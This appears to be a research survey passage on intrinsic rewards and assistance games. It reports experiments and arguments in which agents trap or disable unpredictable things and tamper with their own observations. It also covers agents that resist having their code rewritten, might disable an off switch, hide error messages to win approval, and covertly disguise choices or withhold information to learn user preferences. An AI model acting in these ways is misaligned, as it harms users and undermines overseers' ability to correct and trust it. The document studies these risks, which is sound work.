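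These beliefs are about the learned code, not the objects themselves. If the code leaves out the goat, the agent loses nothing when the goat wanders off, so it has no reason to fence it in. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to find things the model predicts badly. They kept seven versions of the prediction network and rewarded this policy for reaching situations where their predictions differed. They used its experience only to train the belief model. The control policy, whose behaviour they were studying, learned from its own episodes.

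The exploration policy's curiosity is fairly harmless, since it only finds out what exists, but its discoveries give the control policy something to control.

### Four rewards and a mixture

Rhinehart and colleagues trained control policies on several rewards. In the formulas below, b is the agent's current belief and b̄ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode.

- Certainty: −H(b), the negative entropy of the current belief.
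- Infogain: D(b ‖ predicted belief), the distance between the belief after the latest image and the model's prediction before it, averaged over what the previous state might have been.
- Niche creation: Σ b(x) log b̄(x), which is high when the agent believes the world is in a state it has often believed it to be in. This is the SMiRL reward applied to beliefs.
- IC2, their main reward: −D(b ‖ b̄), which is high when the current belief resembles the average one.

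The name IC2 is short for "intrinsic control via information capture". They also tested the sum of niche creation and infogain.

Writing out the logarithms shows that niche creation equals certainty plus IC2. IC2 therefore rewards the agent when its belief stays the same, whether or not that belief is sharp, while niche creation also rewards sharpness.

A simple invented case shows how the rewards differ. At each step a box lands in the left or right half of a room with equal chance, wherever it was before. The agent can look away, watch the box, or freeze it and remember where it is. Once the average belief has settled, the rewards per step in bits are:

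| Agent's behaviour | Certainty | Infogain | Niche creation | IC2 | Niche creation + infogain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Watches | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Freezes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for infogain does better by watching the box than by freezing it, because a frozen box provides no new information. An agent rewarded for certainty does equally well either way, as long as it can keep the box in view. With several boxes and a narrow view it can't, so freezing earns more reward. Of the five rewards, only niche creation favours freezing even when the agent can keep the box in view.

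In the IC2 column, an agent that ignores the box and stays permanently unsure about it does as well as one that freezes it, because neither agent's belief ever changes. Real objects don't jump about like this one, though. When a slow-moving object leaves view, the agent's belief about it spreads out gradually, and IC2 penalises the agent as it does. This may be partly why the trained IC2 agents did not simply ignore things.

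Rhinehart and colleagues write that minimising belief entropy is equivalent to maximising information gain. By the entropy identity in the previous section, this holds only when actions do not change the entropy of the predicted belief, and freezing a box does change it. They nearly acknowledge this when they note that the certainty reward amounts to mere state estimation unless the world contains uncertainty beyond the robot's own state.

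### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

They tested the rewards in three simulated worlds where an agent with a limited view could affect moving things.

The first environment had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, and the agent could "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. The larger version had five particles, and the agent saw a 5×5 patch of a 15×15 grid. The second was an arena from Doom, where the agent stood in the middle, turning and shooting at approaching monsters. In the third, a box bounced around a large room, and the agent could freeze it or pin it against a wall.

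The researchers trained each method for 5 million steps on each of three random seeds. They then ran 50 evaluation episodes per seed and measured how many objects the agent had stopped, how often it had them in view and how unpredictable their true positions were. For comparison, they included SMiRL, a random policy, an "oracle" with access to the true state of the world, and an agent rewarded for empowerment, which Belikov defines as the most information an agent's action can carry about the next state. For example, an agent that can step in four directions from the middle of a small grid has 2 bits of empowerment.

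IC2 and the mixture controlled the worlds best overall. The IC2 agent looked for the particles and stopped them, froze the box, and reliably shot monsters while turning steadily in one direction. It was not directly rewarded for any of these behaviors.

The infogain agent found the moving objects and kept them in view but mostly left them alone. In the arena, it turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it. The monster's next move was hard to predict, so each look gave the agent information. Such an agent has a reason to preserve whatever it can't predict, which causes other problems.

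SMiRL, applied here to the images the agent saw, tended to hide from moving objects, and in the two-room world it often retreated to the empty room. Niche creation applies the same reward to beliefs instead of images. In the arena, the niche-creation agent first shot the monsters it could see. Then, because it had no "stand still" action, it flicked left and right over the ground it had just cleared. Scoring beliefs therefore gave the agent a reason to deal with the monsters, but it still kept as few as possible in view afterwards. The certainty agent behaved similarly, with fewer kills and more monsters in view.

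In the box world, the agent with the mixed reward tended to push the box against a wall and leave it unfrozen, bouncing between the wall and the agent at every step. This counted as a capture, and the mixed reward scored slightly higher than IC2 on captures, although the box's position remained less predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the box kept supplying infogain because it could still move. In the few sample episodes for which they plotted the rewards, infogain stayed low when the agent froze the box but rose when it trapped the box and left it able to move. Similarly, in the mixed column of the table, a moving box loses one bit of niche creation and gains one bit of infogain, leaving the total unchanged. The researchers' explanation requires the belief model to be imperfect, since a steady bounce should soon become predictable.

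The agents trained with the four basic rewards and the mixture shared a belief model design, an exploration method and a learning algorithm, so differences between them probably come from the reward formulas. This is good evidence that rewarding an agent based on its beliefs can teach it to interfere with the things those beliefs are about, and that similar-sounding rewards can teach quite different behaviour. However, there were only three seeds, and some runs with the mixed reward went noticeably worse than others.

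The worlds also made interference easy. Rhinehart and colleagues chose them because they contained moving things that the agent could affect, and in two of them a single action stopped an object for good. A person would be harder to stop than the particles, which did not resist or learn to avoid the agent. The experiments show that the incentive is strong enough for a learning algorithm to find when interference is easy. They don't show how strong it would be relative to a task reward, or to the difficulty of influencing someone who can object.

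The experiments are also old by the standards of the field. The control policies were networks with two layers of 128 units, and most of the work ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. The experiments therefore provide limited evidence about the methods a capable agent would use. But the formulas have not changed since 2021, and a more capable agent would have more ways to act on the same incentive.

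### When the unpredictable things are alive

Rhinehart and colleagues describe settings where using their method would be a bad idea. They write that if several robots with niche-type rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, since another robot is a large source of uncertainty. Around living things, an agent without safeguards might learn to "trap or destroy them", but they add that the agent might cooperate instead if it estimated that this would better avoid future uncertainty.

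This is a prediction, not a finding, but it follows naturally from the reward. In the example, the agent uses a fence to make the goat predictable. Taming the goat so that it comes when called, or killing it, would also make it predictable. The formula has no term for the goat's welfare, so the agent would choose whichever option is easiest and most reliable.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes a milder version of the same worry, using an agent that runs a car factory and earns reward for average production. A designer might sensibly subtract a penalty when the expected standard deviation of production is too high. The penalty discourages gambles that raise average output but make actual output erratic. It also gives the agent a reason to gather information and to press the people around it to become more predictable.

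Suppose the factory makes 100 cars a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10 because workers choose their own shifts. If the agent's score is the average minus a penalty equal to the standard deviation, it scores 90. Imposing a rigid timetable that lowers the average to 96 and the standard deviation to 3 would raise the score to 93. The agent would be doing what the designer asked, even though the factory would make four fewer cars a day and the workers could no longer choose their shifts.

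People matter to the agent in this example only because their choices make production harder to forecast. The agent isn't rewarded for learning about them, so the incentive can arise even in systems whose designers never thought of users as a target.

Holtman does not treat all such pressure as sinister. Road safety engineering uses overt and subtle signals to make drivers more predictable, which most of us welcome. Holtman worries that an agent may apply so much pressure that it becomes incompatible with human freedom or dignity. The comparison with roads is limited because predictable drivers are safer for one another, while the factory's penalty measures only how well the agent can forecast its own output.

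Holtman's remedy is an input terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. The design compensates the agent for any reward it would lose through a replacement, which removes its reason to interfere with the terminal. The agent therefore has no incentive to make people's use of the terminal predictable, but it still has an incentive to do so for everything else they do that could affect it. If this pressure towards predictability becomes excessive, people can use the terminal to change the penalty. This works only if someone notices the pressure, which is easy to miss when it builds up slowly, for example through a series of convenient timetables.

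### Belief rewards in 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs apply belief rewards to targets that the agent cannot change. *Belief-Contraction-Driven Active Inverse Source Localization and Characterization* (2025) trains an agent to locate and describe the hidden source of a signal from its measurements, which do not move the source. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the largest standard deviation in its belief falls below a threshold. The episode then ends, so the agent can't earn more by continuing. The robot arm of Liu and colleagues and the spaceship agent of Shih and colleagues cannot change their targets either. This limit, rather than the reward, makes all three designs safe.

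Furutanpey and Dustdar went back to the older ambition of a single reward that works in any surroundings. Theirs is

information gain about how the world works − λ × expected unpredictability of the next state

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In unfamiliar territory the first term dominates and the agent explores. Once it has learned how a place works, that term fades and the penalty is left, so the agent comes to prefer quiet actions. Their aim was to get curiosity and surprise minimisation, in that order, from one formula.

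The agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.71 for the surprise minimiser. In the maze, it reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its peak, but in only 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this decline in an agent with nothing left to learn. One of the standard curiosity methods caught nearly as many butterflies (3.26) and did better in the maze.

Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute the butterfly catching to the agent's novelty reward rather than to an incentive to remove noise. The agent's measure of novelty included the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch put it in a less familiar situation and earned it a reward. The noise penalty may have contributed little. It could still matter elsewhere, because an agent can lower such a penalty either by avoiding unpredictable things or by stopping them, much like Holtman's factory manager.

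Belikov suggests changing the agent's world instead of its reward. In one of his proposed experiments, limited resources would prevent an agent from keeping a stable routine forever, so an agent that stayed in a dark room would eventually starve. In another, each agent in a network would follow its own intrinsic reward, and Belikov asks, among other things, whether the agents would begin to communicate and cooperate. An experiment of this kind could test Rhinehart and colleagues' expectation that robots with niche-type rewards would disable one another.

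## Agents that keep their surroundings unpredictable

An agent rewarded for certainty has a reason to make its surroundings predictable, but one rewarded per unit of information has a reason to keep them unpredictable, because its reward stops once it has nothing left to learn. It does best with a source that never runs out of new information, and if it lacks one it may be able to make one. The infogain agent that left its monsters alive and watched them was a mild case. The strength of this incentive depends on what the designer counts as information.

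### Prediction error and the noisy television

Many curiosity rewards count any failure to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents a network that predicts the result of each action, and a reward of

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

This is nearly the surprise minimiser's reward with the sign reversed. The network keeps training, so familiar places gradually stop producing reward.

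Burda and colleagues ran curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments with no other reward, and the agents often played well. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, every brick the agent knocks out leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it avoids dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works here because game designers are good at using new things to lead players onwards.

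An agent rewarded for prediction error can sit indefinitely in front of a television showing static. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists several sources of prediction error, including too little data, randomness in the outcome, missing information and a model too weak for the job. Only error from too little data is a good reason to explore, and it shrinks as the agent collects data. Static and coin flips are random, so the error they cause never goes away.

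The agent may also produce the randomness itself. Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, to show that an agent can reward itself this way without making progress.

The remote control also defeats what Belikov calls an easy workaround. A second network learns to predict the agent's action from the views before and after it, and the reward counts prediction error only in the features this network uses. This excludes leaves rustling in the wind, which reveal nothing about what the agent did. But a picture that changes whenever the agent presses a button does reveal the action, so it still counts, and the agent keeps earning reward because the next picture is random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports this weakness and traces the wider problem back to Schmidhuber's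 work in 1991.

Schmidhuber's own remedy, known as learning progress, was to reward falls in prediction error. The agent's reward is its model's error on an observation before the model trains on it, minus the error afterwards. Static produces a large error both times, so the reward is close to zero.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) develops this idea and tests it on a 30×30 grid. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. The best guess for each flip is one half, so the model's error there cannot stay below about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, however long it trains. The test compares methods by how well the agent's model predicts the 450 predictable cells after 35,000 steps, so time spent on the coin-flip cells is wasted. This clearly shows whether an agent is drawn to noise, but it can't show whether an agent would create noise, because the agent has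 no way to make a predictable cell noisy.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) treats noise "actively induced by the agent" as part of the problem. After each outcome, its method gives the agent's model a summary of the part that was due to chance, so the remaining error should reflect only what the model could have learned. It is difficult to separate chance from what the model hasn't learned yet, because nearly everything looks random early in training.

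### Throwing a die

Even an agent that separated the two perfectly might have a reason to keep producing random events. Belikov's example is a fair die. Before looking, the agent gives each face a probability of one sixth, and afterwards it knows which face is up. It has gained ln 6, or 1.79 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Each further throw gives it another 1.79 nats.

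This is real, correctly calculated information about the state of the die, but the agent learns nothing lasting, because it already knew that the die was fair.

Suppose instead that the agent didn't know whether the die was fair, and thought it equally likely to be fair or to be loaded so that it lands on six half the time. The first throw would give the agent, on average, 0.065 nats of information about which die it had. However many times it threw the die, it would gain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because that was its initial uncertainty about the die. A single throw of a fair die gives more than twice as much information about which face lands up.

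The rewards are easiest to compare if the agent shakes a die it knows to be fair under a cup, then lifts the cup. It starts out knowing which face is up. The average rewards, in nats, are:

| Reward | Shake | Look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (−log p) | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Information gain about the upper face | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Information gain about whether the die is loaded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
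| Entropy drop for the upper face | −1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Certainty about the upper face | −1.79 | 0 | −1.79 |

The entropy-drop reward subtracts the uncertainty the agent creates, so by the telescoping sum, the rewards for each throw and look add up to zero. This works only if the sum includes the entropy increase from the throw. A programmer who measures entropy only just before and just after each look omits that increase and accidentally implements the reward in the second row of the table.

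Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks that it affects all information-based rewards and probably has no solution on the agent's side. That seems too strong given the third row, since an agent rewarded only for learning lasting facts gets no more reward from the die once it has settled whether the die is loaded. Belikov is right about rewards for tracking a changing state, though. He proposes a world of limited resources, which is meant to make camping unsustainable. Other agents might also disturb a camper, but he notes that they could instead tacitly agree to keep one toy each.

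Learning progress falls between the two cases. It is meant to reward lasting knowledge, but a network with limited memory bases its predictions on recent events. If the agent upsets someone's routine, its predictions get worse, and it then earns reward as they improve again. The formula compares the model before and after training on the same observation, so it doesn't subtract anything for the disruption that made the retraining necessary. An agent can therefore keep earning reward by repeatedly changing how its surroundings behave, as long as each change lasts long enough for the network to learn it.

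### Knowledge-seeking agents

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents is meant to rule this out by definition. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which considers every computable world it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run AIXI. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed replacing AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so that the agent would need no teacher.

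Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the definitions in a common notation. The agent has a list of hypotheses ν, each a full account of how the world responds to any sequence of actions, and gives each a weight w(ν). Its prediction for an observation e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

After seeing e, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The value of a policy is the discounted utility the agent expects from following it:

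V = E[Σ γₖ uₖ]

Here uₖ is the utility at step k and γₖ is the discount. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses the reward it receives as u. In one of Orseau's 2011 versions, u is −log ξ(e), so the agent looks for observations it thought unlikely.

Rewarding the agent for improbable observations works in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one observation. The agent can then be unsure what it will see only if its hypotheses disagree, and whatever it sees will eliminate some of them. If the world contains real randomness, every hypothesis can assign the same low probability to each possible frame of static. The agent then gets a large utility for each frame and eliminates nothing. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a noise source is enough to trap the agent if it has so many possible outputs that each one is less likely than anything the agent could find by exploring.

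Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this with an agent called KL-KSA. Its utility is the entropy of the weights before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. *AIXIjs* gives a derivation showing that the agent's expected utility from an observation is

Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ)

which measures how far the individual hypotheses are from their average. If they all say that the television shows pure static, then each ν equals ξ, every divergence is zero, and the television is worth nothing. The two hypotheses about the die differ a little, with divergences of 0.070 and 0.059 nats, and averaging these gives the 0.065 nats from before.

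KL-KSA's utility is the drop in its entropy over the rules of the whole world, and no action can change those rules. If a month of jazz turns a folk lover into a jazz lover, the user's state has changed, but the rule the agent discovered, that this user responds to jazz in this way, was true all along. With a finite list of hypotheses, the agent's total utility can't exceed the entropy it started with, so it can't keep gaining utility forever by keeping its surroundings unpredictable.

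Aslanides and colleagues ran these agents in small simulated mazes, where a dispenser gave a reward at random, with probability 3/4. In the simpler setup, the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. After finding it, the surprise-seeking agents stayed there, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

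When the agents also had to learn the layout, KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze after 440 steps. These agents planned only six steps ahead, and the maze contained nobody they could disturb, so the results confirm the analysis of noise but provide little evidence about anything else.

### Faking the evidence

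An agent whose reward depends on its observations might tamper with them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do this if they had a "delusion box". This imaginary device sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

A reinforcement learner would set the box to report the maximum reward forever. By their calculation, a learner that expects half the maximum reward without the box will start using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a fixed goal would fake the observations that count as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself a sequence it could predict perfectly, which would cut it off from the world as a dark room would.

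The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility in their paper is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the worlds that fit its history h, so it gains by ruling worlds out. Suppose 1,024 equally likely worlds remain, and all of them contain a delusion box. The agent wrote the box's program, so all 1,024 predict the same fake observations, and seeing them rules out nothing. A look at the real surroundings might rule out half. The agent therefore has no use for the box, or at least won't use it consistently. Orseau put it more simply in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", he said, because the agent already knows what it would be putting there.

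In the same interview, Orseau admitted that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that this could well be called self-delusion. KL-KSA avoids this problem. Orseau also considered an agent that becomes a perfect predictor by jumping into a trap where every observation is the same. A knowledge-seeking agent would assign no value to this, since it would learn nothing there.

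The argument is convincing for the agents it describes, which have unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau present it informally. Strictly, it covers only an agent that already knows which world it is in, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

An agent already knows what it would introduce only if it can work out the consequences of its own code, and real agents can write programs whose output they can't predict. A neural network rewarded for prediction error could feed itself numbers from an ordinary random-number generator and earn reward every time because it can't predict them. A reward for learning progress would give it little for this, but it could keep earning that reward for a long time by running a program that kept producing new, solvable puzzles.

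### Unsettling people and breaking things

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They argue that such an agent has no reason to tamper with its own sensors, because fake observations would teach it nothing. This argument doesn't extend to interfering with the real world, which often teaches the agent a great deal.

Suppose KL-KSA is studying a man. It could tell him falsely that he is about to lose his job and watch what he does. His reaction would rule out some hypotheses about him, so the lie has value to the agent. If his moods were pure chance, with odds the agent knew, it would gain nothing by provoking them repeatedly. But it has a reason to try each kind of provocation until it can predict the result, and a person is complicated enough for that to take years. Human psychologists face a similar temptation but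 have to answer to ethics committees, while the agent's utility function contains no comparable constraint.

An agent rewarded for tracking a person's current state has both of these reasons. Like the assistant that made its user's preference less certain before asking about it, the agent can unsettle the person, find out their new state, and then repeat the process.

When an experiment destroys what it studies, an agent rewarded for information gain has a reason to delay it only while it can still learn by observing. Suppose an agent can learn 1 bit a day by watching an anthill for eight days, after which there is nothing more to see. Digging up the anthill takes one day, yields 5 bits and destroys it. Watching first and then digging yields 13 bits in total, so a patient agent watches for all eight days before it digs. An agent with a daily discount factor below 0.8 digs at once.

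Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA avoids actions it expects to lead into inescapable traps, since a trapped agent stops learning. Avoiding traps protects the agent and whatever it still needs for its research. Ring and Orseau add that if the world (which includes people who might want to correct the agent) can rewrite the agent's code, the agent must prevent this to keep choosing its actions intelligently.

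A trap is also hard to recognise without trying it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed, in any computable world, to do as well in the long run as an agent that knew the world from the start. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the true world, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To be sure of missing nothing, the agent has to keep trying actions whose results it doesn't know, and some of those actions can't be undone.

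BayesExp is one design with this kind of guarantee. It pursues ordinary reward but switches to KL-KSA's policy whenever the expected information gain passes a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops experimenting. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns damage to the agent, which at least reduces the agent's future reward. The agent considers damage to anyone else only if it reduces the agent's own reward or information.

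## Assistants that act on a person to learn the person's preferences

Some assistants, unlike knowledge-seeking agents, are rewarded only for how well things turn out for a person, so they seek information only to improve that outcome.

The standard model is the assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Each of them receives

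r(human's action, assistant's action; θ)

where θ stands for the human's preferences. The assistant starts with a belief about θ and revises it as it watches the human act. What it can learn from an action depends on what the human would have done with other preferences, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. A user who skips every song reveals nothing by skipping a folk song.

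The idea is more than ten years old, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first learning algorithms that provably play such games well in a reasonable time. In the long run, these algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

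They let preferences vary from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't change it. Most work on assistance games goes further and keeps θ constant. In these models, an assistant can't turn a folk lover into a jazz lover, but it can still affect what the person sees and how they answer.

### Why an uncertain assistant defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either press the off switch or let it go ahead. A rational human lets it go ahead only when U is not negative.

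Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is the smaller of two numbers:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Here those are 6 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse. It is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and it makes no difference when the robot is certain.

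Human error weakens the result. This robot still waits if the human makes the wrong choice less than 40% of the time, but a robot that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" also mentions a limitation that matters more for an assistant that seeks information. In the game, the human's decision about the switch is the only evidence about U. If the robot could get evidence elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, collect that evidence and then decide for itself. An assistant that is uncertain about what the human wants has a reason to find out, but it defers to the human only while deferring is the best way to do so.

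### Probing a driver

The mildest way to act on a person for information is to do something and watch the reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a robot car that tests whether a nearby human driver is paying attention. A car that could plan perfectly would run such tests whenever knowing the answer would help it drive. That calculation is intractable, so Sadigh and colleagues added a reward for learning as a substitute:

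reward = drop in belief entropy + λ × task reward

The number λ sets the weight of the ordinary driving task. For each manoeuvre, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would respond, and it favours those for which the responses differ. The researchers built the model of an attentive driver from recordings of people in a driving simulator, then reduced the weight it gives to avoiding collisions to model a distracted driver.

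The car learned to edge into the human's lane, brake in front of the human's car and inch into an intersection. Attentive drivers respond by slowing down, or sometimes by speeding up to get past, while distracted drivers carry on as before. In every simulated situation, the probing car estimated the driver's attentiveness more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or vice versa. Probing again did significantly better in a user study in which Sadigh and colleagues distracted some drivers with mobile phones.

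These tests are informative because a distracted driver fails to react, and the same failure can cause a collision. Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the task reward partly for this reason. They say further work must establish how willing people are to be probed.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) assumes that the driver's state stays the same throughout. But a driver who sees a car drifting towards them may well put their phone down, so the probe can change the state it was meant to measure. The car is rewarded for the drop in entropy whether it has revealed the driver's state or changed it, just as an assistant would be if it changed its user's preferences. The paper reports better results in simulation from probing than from passive learning, and suggests that future work allow the human's state to change.

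The assumption is even harder to defend for newer vehicles that explain their manoeuvres, answer requests and prepare drivers to take control. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) says these vehicles actively help shape the behaviour they observe. Earlier findings about estimating a driver's state may therefore not apply to them.

### Hard choices reveal more than easy ones

A car learns more from a driver when it forces a reaction. Similarly, an observer can learn more about a person's preferences from decisions made under uncertainty. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how that person weighs different mistakes.

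Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats a patient who has a 30% chance of a heart attack and sends home another who has a 25% chance, then c is between 0.25 and 0.30.

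When the test results settle every case, all the probabilities are 0 or 1. Doctors with a threshold of 20% and doctors with a threshold of 60% then treat exactly the same patients. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no algorithm can reliably estimate c from such decisions, however many it sees. When some cases are uncertain, an observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, from

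ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases fall near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738.

Laidlaw and Russell's observer only watches a person's decisions. But their formula suggests, as an inference from their result, that a learner able to choose which decisions the person faces would gain by choosing hard ones. It could do this innocently, by sending the doctor the borderline patients first. It could also withhold a conclusive test result, turning an easy case into a 40% case that reveals the doctor's threshold but puts the patient at greater risk of a wrong decision. Laidlaw and Russell warn that malicious actors could use a better understanding of people's preferences to manipulate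 them.

### Assistants that control what a person sees

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goals exactly would ever have a reason to withhold information from them, such as a test result.

In a partially observable assistance game, each player may see only part of the state. The game specifies the possible states, each player's actions, how those actions change the state, what each player then observes, and a shared reward that depends on a parameter θ known only to the human. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

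An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the human could produce the second from the first, by deleting parts of it or adding noise, but could not do the reverse. For example, a thermometer reading of 23 degrees is more informative than the word "warm". Because the two actions must otherwise be equivalent, the definition does not cover an assistant that unavoidably blocks someone's view while doing something useful.

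Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. Interference makes that person less certain but not systematically wrong, though it could mislead someone who doesn't know the policy.

An aligned assistant often has good reason to reveal bad news. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. With logging off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does best to skip it. With logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which shows the human its failures. Training a model on human approval can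 instead teach it to hide error messages, because hiding them may win better ratings.

### Hiding some facts to convey others

The analysis changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, which lets programs use graphics chips. Of the ten versions that exist, only some are available, and only some of those work with the programmer's other software. The assistant can see which are compatible, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list.

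The assistant's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. If four of the eight available versions work, a programmer choosing from the full list succeeds half the time, while one choosing from the filtered list always succeeds. The programmer can pick anything on the filtered list without knowing that it was filtered. Emmons and colleagues proved that in this game every optimal pair of policies involves observation-interfering actions.

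The classic theorem that extra information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off doesn't apply here, because it concerns someone acting alone. The assistant signals to the programmer through its choice of what to remove. A programmer who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the versions left on the list are compatible, which is more useful than seeing the full list.

Emmons and colleagues therefore gave a second definition, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world but give more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant is following. Filtering the list is interference under the first definition but not the second. The second definition also counts some omissions as interference. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked interferes by not trying the handle,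 because trying it would have shown the human this.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

The assistant can also lack information. In another example, a user must choose one of two machines on a computing cluster to run her job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its processor comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose, and later must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine on her behalf.

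Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. If the assistant labels them correctly, the person picks her favourite processor, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference for GPUs. But if it disguises one of them as a GPU machine, it learns from her choice whether she prefers a CPU or a GPU.

In Emmons and colleagues' version, getting the processor she prefers is worth 1 to her, and the later choice is worth 10 if the assistant gets it right and 0 otherwise. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, and the two are unrelated, the average rewards are:

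| Assistant's action | Her choice | Assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels both machines correctly | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise makes her first choice no better than a coin flip but guarantees that the later one is right. If the later choice were worth V instead of 10, the disguise would be worthwhile for any V above 1. The assistant therefore gains whenever the decision it is learning about matters more than the one it spoils. An assistant that will make many later decisions for the same person has even more to gain.

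The influence raises a reward that the user shares, so she benefits on average, but it still counts as manipulation because it is covert and systematic.

The game has an optimal solution without the disguise. When the user sees two CPU machines, she could choose the left one to indicate that she likes GPUs and the right one to indicate that she doesn't. But nobody would do this without agreeing on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues say that a human acts naively if she takes the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world. They proved that every optimal pair in this game has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels. Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't help, because only she has the missing information.

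### When interference is unnecessary

Four theorems describe when the players can do as well as possible without interference:

| Condition | Some optimal pair avoids |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't | Interfering actions |
| The assistant can send the human any message at no cost | Interfering actions |
| None | Interfering policies |
| Both can send each other any message at no cost | Both kinds, even with a naive human |

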